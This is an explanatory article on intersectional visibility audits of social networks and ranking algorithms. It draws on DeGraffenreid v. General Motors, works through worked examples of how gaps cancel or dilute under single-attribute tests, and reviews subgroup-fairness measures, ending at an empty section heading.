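# Measuring intersectional inequality in social networks and recommendation algorithms

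## What a visibility audit is and where intersectional analysis comes from

A visibility audit checks whether a platform or a ranking shows some groups of people less than others. Social networks, job sites and search engines rank people and their posts, and those ranked low can miss out on followers, clients and interviews. Auditors usually compare groups by one attribute at a time, such as women with men or Black users with white users. An intersectional audit adds groups defined by two or more attributes, such as Black women, because a gap that falls mostly on Black women can be missing from both of the simpler comparisons. This reasoning comes from American employment law, and its standard example is a lawsuit over layoffs at a car plant.

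### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

Emma DeGraffenreid and four other Black women sued General Motors (GM) after losing their jobs at its St. Louis assembly plant. During a recession, the company had laid workers off by seniority, starting with the most recently hired. The rule did not mention race or sex. But the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw reports in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) that GM had hired no Black women before 1964, and that every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in the layoffs. The plaintiffs argued that the seniority rule perpetuated the effects of GM's past refusal to hire Black women.

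The figures in the Eighth Circuit's appeal opinion, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), differ slightly from Crenshaw's. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. GM hired 6 Black women for hourly production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. The layoffs of January 1974 reduced the plant's workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, and every Black woman except the janitor lost her job.

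In September 1975 the trial court declined to decide the case without a trial, but it later reconsidered. The ruling that Crenshaw criticises, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), came from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri on May 4, 1976. The judge split the complaint into a sex claim and a race claim. The sex claim failed, partly because Missouri law had restricted women's working hours and partly because GM had employed women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Those women were white and worked in the cushion room, where the plant made seats and upholstery and where no Black woman worked. The court took their presence to mean that there was no past sex discrimination for the seniority rule to carry forward.

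The court never tested the race claim. The judge thought it viable but wanted it joined to *Mosley v. General Motors*, a race discrimination suit already before another judge. The plaintiffs objected that this would defeat the purpose of their suit, which was about race and sex together. The *Mosley* judge refused the merger, and the *DeGraffenreid* judge then dismissed the whole action. Retellings can leave out that the race claim went untested. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) illustrates the case with an invented workforce of 50 Black men and 50 white women, which is balanced by race and by sex but includes no Black women. The example shows the danger fairly, but the court in St. Louis made only the comparison by sex.

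The judge would not consider race and sex together. The women could sue over race, over sex, or "alternatively either, but not a combination of both". Otherwise, the judge feared, new protected classes would multiply without end. The worry has some basis. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combined groups, and Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, list how finely to divide people among the field's particular difficulties. But this is an argument for choosing groups carefully, and the plaintiffs had chosen one group, for a reason that was clear from GM's hiring figures.

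The Eighth Circuit did not entirely accept the lower court's reasoning. But after two new Supreme Court decisions, it upheld part of the dismissal on other grounds and sent the rest back.

### What Crenshaw claimed

Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality to describe what the court had missed. She argues that Black women's disadvantage may resemble that of white women or Black men. Often it is the combined effect of race and sex discrimination, which she calls double-discrimination. Sometimes Black women experience discrimination specifically as Black women, in a form that is not the sum of race and sex discrimination. She compares these possibilities to an accident at a crossroads, where the cars may come from one street, the other or several directions at once, and the skid marks do not always show which driver caused the harm.

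These four possibilities produce different audit results. Suppose a job site ranks Black women too low. If it treats them as it treats white women, a comparison of women with men will reveal the problem. If it treats them as it treats Black men, a comparison by race will reveal it. If the two penalties add together, each comparison will reveal only part of the problem, and neither will show how low Black women are ranked. If only Black women are penalized, the results for white women and Black men can dilute the penalty in the averages or cancel it out.

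A single-attribute audit makes only those two comparisons. An intersectional audit also covers combined groups, which are defined by two or more attributes at once, and especially doubly marginalised groups, whose members are on the disadvantaged side of two attributes. The interaction is the part of a combined group's gap that the gaps for its separate attributes do not predict. Its size depends on whether gaps are measured as differences or ratios, because two penalties that add exactly in percentage points generally do not multiply exactly as ratios.

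Crenshaw's article contains a tension over whether the disadvantages of race and gender simply add up. Early on, she writes that "the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and quantitative researchers have mostly followed that line. Martin-Gutierrez, Cartier van Dissel and Karimi (2024), in *Intersectional inequalities in social networks*, for example, treat the rejection of simple addition as central to intersectionality. But the fourfold statement, nine pages later, includes simple addition as one of the ways in which Black women are disadvantaged. An auditor who looks only for an interaction will therefore pass a platform on which Black women come last because the separate disadvantages of race and gender add up.

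A second case in the article, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, should worry auditors more than DeGraffenreid does. Moore, a Black woman, said that her employer had passed her over for promotion. Between 1976 and 1979, white men held at least 70% of the company's first-level supervisor posts and Black women never held more than 2.2%. No Black women worked in the top five labour grades. The court would not let Moore represent all women, because she had complained only as a Black woman, so she could not use the figures for all women or all Black workers. She was left with the figures for Black women, which the court narrowed further to those it considered qualified. The court observed that even by Moore's own benchmark, Black women were only two promotions short of the expected number, and it did not think this shortfall proved anything.

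So Black women lost one case because a court treated them as the same as white women, and another because a court treated them as too different. Crenshaw anticipates the objection that it is inconsistent to criticize both rulings, and answers that discrimination need not run in only one direction. The lesson for auditors is to report results for the combined group alongside those for the broader groups, never in place of them.

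The idea of intersectionality predates the term. In April 1964, senators were considering whether to keep sex as a protected characteristic in Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that bans employment discrimination. *Intersectionality and Title VII* (Mayeri, 2015) recounts that the lawyer Pauli Murray circulated a memorandum arguing that a Black woman could hardly ever tell whether race or sex was the reason for her treatment. By the mid-1990s most courts had stopped rejecting combined claims out of hand, but people who bring them still fare worse than other plaintiffs. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1137 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2024) quotes the sponsors of a California bill, who put the success rate at 15% for these plaintiffs and 31% for others. The rates alone do not show the reason for the gap, but the sponsors suspected the structure of the law, the difficulty of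 the evidence and the scepticism of judges. In the committee's own example, which resembles the St. Louis case with race and sex swapped, an employer answers a Black woman's race claim by pointing to the Black men it has hired. California's governor signed the bill on September 27, 2024, making the state the first to write combined characteristics into its discrimination law, according to Workforce Bulletin's *California Is the First State to Adopt Intersectionality of Protected Characteristics*.

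### What an auditor compares

Government economists developed the original audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Computer scientists borrowed the term, and Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, defines an algorithm audit as "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior". The auditor does not need the system's code and can often just collect its output and check it for a pattern. A visibility audit checks whether some groups are seen less than others.

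Most of the systems in question are rankings, feeds or people recommenders. A ranking is an ordered list, such as the candidates a recruiter sees after searching a job site. A feed is the stream of posts that a platform selects and orders for each user. A people recommender is an algorithm that suggests accounts to follow or connect with.

Visibility is how much a person or their content is seen, whether through the network, the algorithm or both. Exposure is the narrower term for the attention that a ranking or feed is expected to give a person or item. It is usually computed from position, because people at the top of a list get more attention than people further down. In networks, the usual measure of visibility is in-degree, the number of incoming ties a person has, such as followers or friendship nominations. Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues use in-degree as a stand-in for popularity,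 visibility and access to support. Someone can have a high in-degree but little exposure, for example if they have 100,000 followers but their posts always appear at the bottom of the feed.

In-degree is unequal before any algorithm acts, and one reason is homophily, the tendency to connect with people who share an attribute. When everyone prefers to follow people like themselves, members of a large group have more potential followers. In one network that Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues simulated with both gender and race, women as a whole had slightly more incoming ties than men, but Black women had roughly half as many as Black men and a third as many as white people.

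Algorithms can disadvantage both the people who want to be seen, such as creators, job candidates, freelancers and anyone else with an account to promote, and the users who are shown the results. Among the audits that Bandy reviews, Hannák and colleagues found that the freelance marketplace TaskRabbit tended to list workers who appeared to be Black below workers who appeared to be white. Chen and colleagues found men ranked above women with equivalent features on the job sites Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. On the user side, Asplund and colleagues found that artificial profiles imitating white users received more housing advertisements, while those imitating African American users received more advertisements for predatory rent-to-own schemes. Greater visibility is also not always better. When Noble searched Google for "black girls" in 2013, five of the top ten results were sexualised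 or pornographic, a harm that counting exposure would not detect.

An auditor can compare one group with another or with an outside benchmark. Kay and colleagues, for instance, compared the share of women in Google's image results for various occupations with official US employment figures. With either comparison, the result depends heavily on who is counted. An auditor might include all the workers on a site or only those with similar experience and ratings. The court in *Moore* counted only qualified Black women, and that choice helped decide the case.

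Most published audits are done by people outside the platforms. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024. Platforms themselves led only three, at Alibaba, Twitter and LinkedIn. Outsiders' methods are limited by what they can access. In 87 of the studies, researchers collected results without any personalisation, in 48 they modelled users with particular characteristics, and in 32 they recruited real people to help. Only one study examined code. Ordinary users also run their own tests. In 2025, some changed the gender on their LinkedIn profiles to see whether their posts would reach more people.

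Platforms hold the full logs and can change their systems, so they can directly fix the problems their internal audits find. Geyik and colleagues examined LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters and adjusted its ranking, which raised the share of queries with gender-representative results from 50% to 95%. LinkedIn adopted the new ranking worldwide. The change improved representation by gender, but this measure doesn't show whether the additional women were mostly white. Regulators, the third kind of auditor, have the advantage that they can compel platforms to cooperate. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can order a very large platform to give access to its databases and explain its algorithms.

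Intersectional audits are still scarce. Only 46 of the 176 studies that Urman and colleagues reviewed looked at any group attribute. Of those 46, 38 covered gender and 17 covered race, and 12 of the gender studies considered no other group attribute. Even an audit that covers both race and gender may not be intersectional, since it can report results for each separately without examining combinations of the two. In the earlier review, Bandy classed 3 of 21 discrimination audits as intersectional. Two of those tested face-analysis software, and only the TaskRabbit audit, which also covered the marketplace Fiverr, examined how people are ranked.

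### The order of the work

An audit of this kind goes through six steps, and mistakes made early are hard to repair later.

1. Define the question: which system, who might be losing out, and what counts as being seen. The wording matters. Someone who asked about GM's hiring in 1973 would have found a plant taking on more than a hundred Black women. Someone who asked about its layoffs a few months later would have found nearly all of them gone.
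2. Choose the groups, preferably before seeing any results. Anyone who tries enough combinations will find a gap somewhere by luck.
3. Identify who belongs to each group. Many profiles do not state race, so auditors ask people, or infer it from names and photographs and accept some errors.
4. Measure what each group receives, whether that is rank, exposure, in-degree or something else.
5. Estimate the gaps, with their uncertainty. This is where Moore's claim came to grief, because a handful of people cannot support much of a conclusion in either direction.
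6. Explain the cause. GM's seniority rule looked only at dates of hire, and it hit Black women hardest because of whom the company had earlier refused to employ. A people recommender that favours accounts with many followers can do the same with a network in which people have long preferred to follow others like themselves. The auditor has to work out how much of the gap the network already contained and how much the algorithm added.

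## How a gap at an intersection escapes tests of one attribute at a time

In 1979, three years after the ruling in *DeGraffenreid*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and four other American federal agencies told employers how to check their hiring for discrimination. According to their guide, *Questions & Answers*, it was enough to compare men with women and Black applicants with white ones, without comparing the rates for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was "unlikely to have an impact against a subgroup". Employers still had to keep records, and the apparent exclusion of a subgroup could suggest discrimination.

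Whether the agencies were right is largely a matter of arithmetic, which is easiest to follow with an example. An invented platform has 1,000 creators: 50 women and 150 men from an ethnic minority, and 350 women and 450 men from the majority. An auditor counts each creator's impressions, the number of times the platform shows their posts to someone.

### Cancellation

Suppose the platform hands out 100,000 impressions in a week, an average of 100 per creator, as follows.

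| Group | Creators | Impressions | Mean | Difference from 100 | Creators × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority women | 50 | 3,000 | 60.0 | −40.0 | −2,000 |
| Minority men | 150 | 17,000 | 113.3 | +13.3 | +2,000 |
| Majority women | 350 | 37,000 | 105.7 | +5.7 | +2,000 |
| Majority men | 450 | 43,000 | 95.6 | −4.4 | −2,000 |

The 400 women share 40,000 impressions and the 600 men share 60,000. The 200 minority creators share 20,000 and the 800 majority creators share 80,000. Each of these four groups averages 100 impressions per creator, so an audit that tests one attribute at a time finds no gap, even though minority women average 60.

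In the last column, minority women as a group receive 2,000 fewer impressions than they would at an average of 100 each. For minority creators as a whole to average 100, minority men must receive 2,000 too many. For women as a whole to average 100, majority women must also receive 2,000 too many. Majority men must then be 2,000 short, or men as a whole would average more than 100. So in this two-by-two table of gender against ethnicity, group size times deviation from the average must sum to zero along every row and column. The deviations themselves can be very unequal because the groups differ in size. A shortfall of 2,000 amounts to 40 impressions for each minority woman but only 4.4 for each majority man.

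The gap could be much larger without changing the single-attribute averages. If minority women received no impressions, those averages would still be exactly 100 as long as minority men averaged 133.3, majority women 114.3 and majority men 88.9.

For the gaps to cancel exactly, however, the gender gap has to change direction between the two ethnic groups, and by amounts that offset each other. In the table, minority women get about half as many impressions as minority men, while majority women get 11% more than majority men. This would be quite a coincidence on a platform that nobody has adjusted, but less so where engineers have tuned a ranking until the gender gap and the ethnic gap each disappear, because that procedure does not compare the four groups. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025), a paper on training models towards this kind of parity, concedes that a model can match rates on each attribute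 "while serving a small intersection badly". It describes its own results as a marginal audit, meaning one that tests one attribute at a time.

### Dilution

A gap can also escape notice when no other group's advantage offsets it. Suppose minority women again average 60 and everyone else averages 100. Women now average 95 against 100 for men, a ratio of 0.95. Minority creators average 90 against 100 for the majority, a ratio of 0.90. Both comparisons correctly show a disadvantage, but neither looks alarming, even though the ratio for minority women against everyone else is 0.60.

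Many readers of such an audit would apply the four-fifths rule, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) states for "any race, sex, or ethnic group". Under this rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate usually indicates adverse impact. Applied to impressions, 0.95 and 0.90 pass comfortably. The EEOC guide also exempts groups below 2% of the workforce or labour force from the yearly check. Minority women are 5% of the creators here, so this exemption would not cover them, but an auditor who followed the instruction to compare by race and by sex separately could still overlook them.

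The amount of dilution depends on the combined group's share of the broader one. If that share is *s* and the combined group receives a fraction *r* of what everyone else receives, the broader group's ratio is 1 − *s*(1 − *r*). In this example, *r* is 0.6. Minority women are an eighth of all women, so the ratio for women is 1 − 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.95. They are a quarter of minority creators, so the ratio for minority creators is 0.90. If the platform hid minority women entirely, the ratio for women would fall only to 0.875 and would still pass. The comparison by ethnicity would fail only if minority women received less than a fifth of what everyone else receives.

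The agencies' reasoning would have held up better if "no adverse impact" had meant no gap at all. A diluted gap does leave a trace, and only cancellation removes it completely. But the agencies also allowed a fifth of slack, and a small group can vanish inside that. (The rule itself may not last. In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, a description that fits this one.)

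An auditor could drop the threshold and test whether 0.95 differs from 1 by more than chance. This test is less likely to detect a gap than a test of the intersection, even though it includes more people. If impressions vary equally within every group, a 40-point gap for 50 creators is easier to distinguish from noise than a 5-point gap for 400.

Uneven group composition can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose every minority creator averages 60 and every majority creator 100, whatever their gender. Men then average 90 and women 95, because a quarter of the men belong to the minority and only an eighth of the women do. The platform seems to favour women, although gender makes no difference within either ethnic group. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) describes the best-known real case, with university departments in place of ethnic groups. In autumn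 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Women had the higher acceptance rate in most of the departments the paper shows, but they had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Computer scientists call the general problem fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with the same pattern as the invented workforce of Hsu and colleagues. In a population split evenly by race and, independently, by gender, a classifier (a program that sorts people into accepted and rejected) accepts only Black men and white women. The differences cancel, so it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, even though it accepts everyone in two of the four intersectional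 groups and no one in the other two. In the paper's experiments, ordinary machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data without anyone intending them.

They propose to demand parity for many groups at once. For a group *g*, let α(*g*) be its share of the population, and let β(*g*) be the absolute difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. A classifier satisfies their condition, called statistical parity subgroup fairness, if

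α(*g*) × β(*g*) ≤ γ

for every group *g* in a chosen collection, where γ is the tolerance. A second version makes the same demand for false positive rates, computed only among people who should have been rejected.

The condition multiplies each group's deviation by its size, so a large shortfall in a small group can produce a low score. An auditor can apply it to the 1,000 creators by expressing each difference as a fraction of the overall average. In the cancellation table, minority women then score 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. Majority men score 0.45 × 0.044, which is also about 0.02, as do the remaining two groups. An auditor who ranked the groups by this score could not tell the group that lost 40% of its visibility from the one that lost 4.4%. A group's shortfall cannot exceed 100% of the average, so a group that makes up 5% of creators can never score above 0.05 for a shortfall. If γ were 0.05,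 the platform could hide minority women completely and still satisfy the condition for that group.

Kearns and colleagues weight each group's violation by the group's size because estimates for tiny groups are unreliable. The weighting lets them prove that one sample of moderate size will accurately estimate the violations of all the groups at the same time. Hsu and colleagues, who adopt the same definition, describe the weighting as a concession to this difficulty. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, object that it fails to protect minorities. They construct a population of 991 groups, one with 1% of the people and 990 with 0.1% each. At first, the classifier accepts everyone in the larger group and half of each small group. It then changes to accept everyone in 495 of the small groups and no one in the other 495,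 but still accepts everyone in the larger group. For 99% of the population, the deviation from the overall acceptance rate grows about a hundredfold. The size-weighted measure does not change, because the larger group still has the largest weighted deviation.

The example is a little unfair to Kearns and colleagues, whose collections can include unions of groups. The 495 rejected groups together make up almost half the population, and their union would violate the condition badly. But the collection will include that union only if a simple rule can describe it, and unions don't help with a single isolated group of 50 women, which has no other group to be combined with.

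Size weighting also weakens the guarantee that fairness to every combined group ensures fairness to the broader ones. If all the combined groups have exactly equal rates, the broader groups must too, since their rates are averages of those equal rates. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) derives this from the law of total probability. With a tolerance and size weights, the guarantee can fail. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) gives an example with two attributes in which the combined groups do well on the measure of Kearns and colleagues while a single-attribute gap of 0.4 remains. This happens because the measure gives very little weight to deviations in sparse groups. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) addresses the problem by scoring a system on the larger of its combined-group gap and its single-attribute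 gap. An auditor can get the same protection by reporting both gaps.

### Why the search can be hard

For two binary attributes, an auditor computes four averages, but many attributes produce too many groups to check this way. Kearns and colleagues also want to cover more complex groups, such as everyone whose weighted score over 18 attributes exceeds a threshold. They cannot cover every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. They therefore include only groups that a reasonably simple rule over the protected attributes can pick out.

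Finding an unfair group of this kind is the same task as predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. For the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, someone who knows only race and gender could guess "rejected" for Black women and "accepted" for everybody else. That guess is right for three quarters of the population, whereas a coin flip would be right for half. In general, the larger a group's size times its deviation, the more such a guess outperforms a coin flip. Conversely, if half of all people are accepted and some rule over the protected attributes predicts the decisions better than chance, either the people it predicts will be accepted or the people it predicts will be rejected form an unfair group.

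Theorists call this prediction task weak agnostic learning. The learner has to find a rule that does somewhat better than guessing, even if no rule in the class fits the data exactly. This is known to be very hard, which makes auditing hard too. Kearns and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are some populations that no efficient method can audit, even when the groups are as simple as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. An efficient method is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Getting enough data is less of an obstacle, because although *d* yes-or-no attributes have 2^*d* full combinations, the sample needed to estimate all the size-weighted violations grows only in proportion to *d*.

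These are worst cases, and common learning methods such as logistic regression often succeed on real data, but without a guarantee. An auditor can directly check any group the search finds, but a search that finds nothing may have failed. Hsu and colleagues looked for conditions under which finding nothing would be evidence that there was no such group. They found an efficient method for attributes that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with a guarantee for groups on one side of a dividing line through the centre of the data. If the line may lie anywhere, they proved that no efficient method can guarantee anything useful, assuming that a well-known problem in cryptography is hard. Race and gender are not Gaussian, so this guarantee does not cover them. With only two or three attributes, an auditor can avoid the problem by checking every combination.

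### When single-attribute results limit the combined gap

An auditor may have access only to published single-attribute averages and the sizes of the groups. Without further assumptions, these are not very informative about minority women. In the cancellation example, minority creators share 20,000 impressions, and minority women could have received none or all of them, so their average could be anything from 0 to 400. The same totals limit the average for majority men to between 88.9 and 133.3. Single-attribute results are most informative about the largest combined group, which is seldom the one an auditor is worried about.

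Molina and Loiseau identify conditions under which single-attribute gaps limit the gap between combined groups. They measure unfairness as the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates, so equal treatment scores zero. Their main exact result requires the attributes to be independent in the population, so that knowing a creator's gender doesn't help predict their ethnicity, and also independent among people who received the same outcome. The largest gap between combined groups is then no bigger than the sum of the largest gaps for each attribute. Adding logarithms means multiplying ratios, so if the lowest single-attribute ratios are 0.95 and 0.90, the lowest combined ratio is at least 0.855.

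In the dilution example it was 0.60, and the platform meets neither condition. If gender and ethnicity were independent, there would be 80 minority women instead of 50. If they were independent among the impressions, minority women would have received about 7,000 of them instead of 3,000.

Independence given the outcome is the more demanding condition. Molina and Loiseau give a counterexample with two independent yes-or-no attributes and four groups of equal size. Two groups have an acceptance rate of one quarter and the other two a rate of three quarters, arranged so that every single-attribute rate is one half. The single-attribute gaps are therefore zero, even though two of the groups are accepted at three times the rate of the other two. Independence given the outcome rules this out, but only because, together with the first condition, it makes the attributes' effects on the acceptance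 rate multiply. The bound thus assumes that there is no interaction on the ratio scale, which is one of the things an intersectional audit is meant to detect. Molina and Loiseau say that the two conditions are almost never met.

They also prove a looser bound that needs neither condition. It adds 2√2 × *s*\*/√δ to the sum of the single-attribute gaps, where *s*\* measures how far the attributes are from being independent and δ is the proportion of comparisons for which the bound may fail. Each comparison draws two people at random with the same outcome. At δ = 0.1, the value in their experiments, an *s*\* of just 0.1 loosens the bound by a factor of about 2.4.

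Comparisons involving a group of 5% make up slightly less than 10% of all such draws, so the bound could hold even if every comparison involving minority women exceeded it. In tests on 1990 US census data with eight protected attributes at a time, Molina and Loiseau found their bounds "not very effective". A simple estimate that combines the single-attribute gaps as if the attributes were independent came reasonably close to the true combined gap on average, which makes it useful for a first look at a data set with too many groups to count. However, it would have missed the gap for minority women in the cancellation example.

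### Worse off, and worse off than predicted

Suppose the auditor has all four averages: 100 impressions for majority men, 80 for majority women, 75 for minority men and 58 for minority women. Minority women receive the fewest impressions, but whether they receive fewer than their gender and ethnicity would separately predict depends on the method of prediction.

Being a woman lowers the average by 20 impressions and belonging to the minority lowers it by 25. Subtracting both gives an additive forecast of 100 − 20 − 25 = 55 for minority women. Applying both reductions as percentages gives a multiplicative forecast of 100 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 60. The observed average, 58, is above the additive forecast and below the multiplicative one. From the same four numbers, a researcher using the additive forecast could report that the two disadvantages partly offset each other, while one using the multiplicative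 forecast could report that they compound.

The two forecasts differ by the product of the two penalties divided by the reference group's average, here 20 × 25 / 100 = 5. When each penalty is 5 impressions, the forecasts differ by a quarter of an impression and the choice between them hardly matters. When the penalties are large, the choice can change the main finding. Some interactions, however, remain on any scale. In the dilution example, neither attribute lowers the average by itself, so both methods forecast 100 for minority women, who average 60. In the cancellation example, the gender gap changes direction between the ethnic groups, and no rescaling that keeps the averages in order can remove that reversal.

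Auditors could borrow epidemiologists' names for these quantities. The joint disparity is the difference between the doubly disadvantaged group and the doubly advantaged one, here 42 impressions. *Intersectional equity in health care*, a study of patients in northern Sweden, uses the term referent disparity for the effect of one disadvantage among people who lack the other, here 20 for gender and 25 for ethnicity. *Languishing in the crossroad?* explains that the excess intersectional disparity is the joint disparity minus both referent disparities: 42 − (20 + 25) = −3. These measures are all on the additive scale. Older work tends to use the relative scale, according to *Disparities in fruit and vegetable intake at the intersection of gender*, which describes models that estimate relative inequalities as the conventional approach. It is therefore important to check the scale before comparing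 interactions across studies.

Differences and ratios suit different purposes. Differences count the impressions people would gain if the disparity disappeared, so they suit questions about the size of the harm. Ratios suit processes that work in stages. If one group has 80% as many followers as another, and the feed shows its posts to 75% as large a share of those followers, the ratios multiply and its posts reach 60% as many followers, even if the feed adds no extra penalty for people who face both disadvantages. An auditor should choose the scale before seeing the data, explain the choice, and report the four averages so that others can redo the calculation.

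A group can be clearly worse off than the most advantaged group even when the excess is negative. *When social identities intersect* examined stunted growth among children in India. For Muslim children from the castes officially classed as Other Backward Classes, the joint disparity with Hindu children from forward castes was 0.17. The referent disparities were 0.16 for religion and 0.11 for caste, which add up to 0.27, so the excess was −0.10.

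A study of older adults in England, *Mapping intersectional inequalities in biomarkers of healthy ageing and chronic disease*, likewise found disparities between combined groups but no multiplicative interaction. It notes that similar analyses of other health outcomes have usually found little or no interaction, and concludes that the actual disparities matter more than their statistical make-up. That priority seems right for an audit of visibility, because whether minority women are being seen does not depend on a choice of scale. The interaction matters later, when someone has to decide whether separate fixes for gender and ethnicity would be enough.

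The group with the largest interaction may not be the worst off. *The compounding burden of disability in Mexico* used census records for 10.7 million people to measure who lacked social security. Among indigenous women with a disability, 19.8% lacked it, which was 1.6 points above the additive forecast of 18.2% and the largest excess of any group in the study. Indigenous men with a disability exceeded their forecast by only 0.6 points, but 22.1% of them lacked social security.

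## Choosing the groups to compare

The invented platform had only four groups, so anyone who looked at all four averages would notice the minority women. People on a real platform also differ in age, disability, nationality, religion and much else, so the auditor has to choose which attributes to include, how finely to divide each one, and which combinations to compare.

Each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Two genders, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups, and one more yes-or-no attribute makes 80. Among 1,000 creators, 80 groups would have an average of 12.5 members, and many would have fewer. These counts include only groups defined by every attribute at once. An auditor may also want to study broader groups, such as Black women of all ages or older women of every ethnicity. Including broader groups, gender, ethnicity and age alone produce 89 groups: 11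 defined by one attribute, 38 by two and 40 by all three.

Coarser categories keep the number of groups down, but they can merge people whose situations differ. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that discrimination in Europe often falls on specific groups, such as Hungarian Roma in the housing market and Maghrebi French people in the labour market. A single category for ethnic minorities would hide both. Their illustrative list has three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2,592 groups even without age. Age has no natural divisions. If a platform starts to show people's posts less when they turn 50, an age band of 45 to 64 will understate the gap because it includes people under 50.

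### Three ways to draw up the list

The most literal procedure is to test every combination of the listed attributes. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure based on this idea, called differential fairness. It requires the ratio between any two combined groups' chances of a given outcome to lie between e^−ε and e^ε, where ε is a tolerance. At ε = 0 all groups have the same chances, and the four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. Groups count equally regardless of size, so 50 minority women count as much as 450 majority men. Researchers also don't have to guess in advance which groups might be disadvantaged.

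But the result depends on the most unequal pair, and 40 groups form 780 pairs. Some very small groups will have extreme rates by chance. If a group has no successes, the ratio is unusable. Foulds and colleagues handle this by in effect adding a few imaginary people to every group, though Gohar and Cheng warn that this can miss high-risk groups that are absent from the data.

An auditor can instead test a short list of groups, each chosen for a stated reason. The reason may be historical, such as GM's refusal to hire Black women before 1964, or legal, or it may come from users who have noticed something wrong on the platform. Testing five groups instead of 40 makes a false finding by chance less likely, and the auditor can more easily seek out extra members of each group. But the list includes only groups its makers already suspect are worth testing. In the Mexican census study, an auditor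 who listed only indigenous women with a disability would have overlooked the men, who were worse off.

A search over the data, like that of Kearns and colleagues, can find groups that nobody thought to list. But it takes a lot of computation, and the result may be hard to interpret. A weighted score over 18 attributes can pick out people whom nobody has treated as a group and who would not recognise themselves as one. Gohar and Cheng report the philosopher Youjin Kong's objection that definitions that admit only the groups a method can find efficiently are arbitrary, and so contribute to the gerrymandering they were supposed to prevent. In response, Gohar and Cheng propose involving more of the people affected in designing the measures.

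An audit can use all of these procedures for different purposes. It can base its main conclusions on the short list of groups fixed in advance. A table of every combination, with the number of people in each, lets outsiders look for what the auditor missed. A gap found by searching is a lead to check on new data.

### When the groups that matter are too small to measure

Himmelreich and colleagues describe a dilemma in auditing small groups. The people with the strongest moral claim to a check often face several disadvantages at once, and their groups have the least data. If the auditor treats these groups like any other, the results become meaningless. For example, if a system is either right or wrong about each person, its accuracy for a group of one can only be 0% or 100%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) found that standard measures often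 flag gaps in combined groups that are essentially noise. If the auditor instead drops small groups or relaxes the standard for them, the people who most need protection receive less of it than anyone else.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose conditions that any solution should meet. The first, which they call minimal justice, is that the standard of fairness must not be lower for disadvantaged groups, although it need not be higher. Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted condition fails this test because it is looser for small groups. Another condition is that a measure should apply one idea of fairness throughout. Himmelreich and colleagues criticize Molina and Loiseau's probabilistic approach for aiming at equality while letting a small share of people face any amount of discrimination.

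They also want measures that don't reward developers for having little data on a group. Suppose a system is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the data. The size-weighted gap is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007. If the developers then collect more data until the group makes up 20% of the total, and the accuracies stay the same, the weighted gap rises to 0.14. (The paper misprints this as 0.014.) The developers would have scored better by not collecting the extra data, even though the system is no less accurate.

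To illustrate how to meet these conditions, Himmelreich and colleagues replace equality with a minimum that every group must reach, however well the others do. The auditor can then be an optimist, who presumes the system is fair until the data show that some group is below the minimum, or a pessimist, who presumes it is unfair until the data show that every group meets it.

Suppose a job site must shortlist at least 30% of the applicants in each group, and it shortlists 40% of both a group of 500 and a group of 20. The paper's formula gives a plausible range of about 36% to 44% for the large group and 22% to 58% for the small one. The optimist passes the site on both groups, and the pessimist passes it only on the large one. The optimist would still pass the site if it had shortlisted only 4 of the 20 applicants in the small group.

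So the optimist's test gives small groups little protection in practice, even though the written standard is the same for everyone. In principle, it also gives a platform a reason not to collect more data, since more data might expose a failure. But when Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on growing samples of benchmark datasets, the optimist's score generally rose with the amount of data. The pessimist's test protects small groups better, but no platform could pass it for 2,592 groups, most of them nearly empty. It is workable only with a short list of groups, so someone still has to decide which groups belong on it.

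### The objection about power

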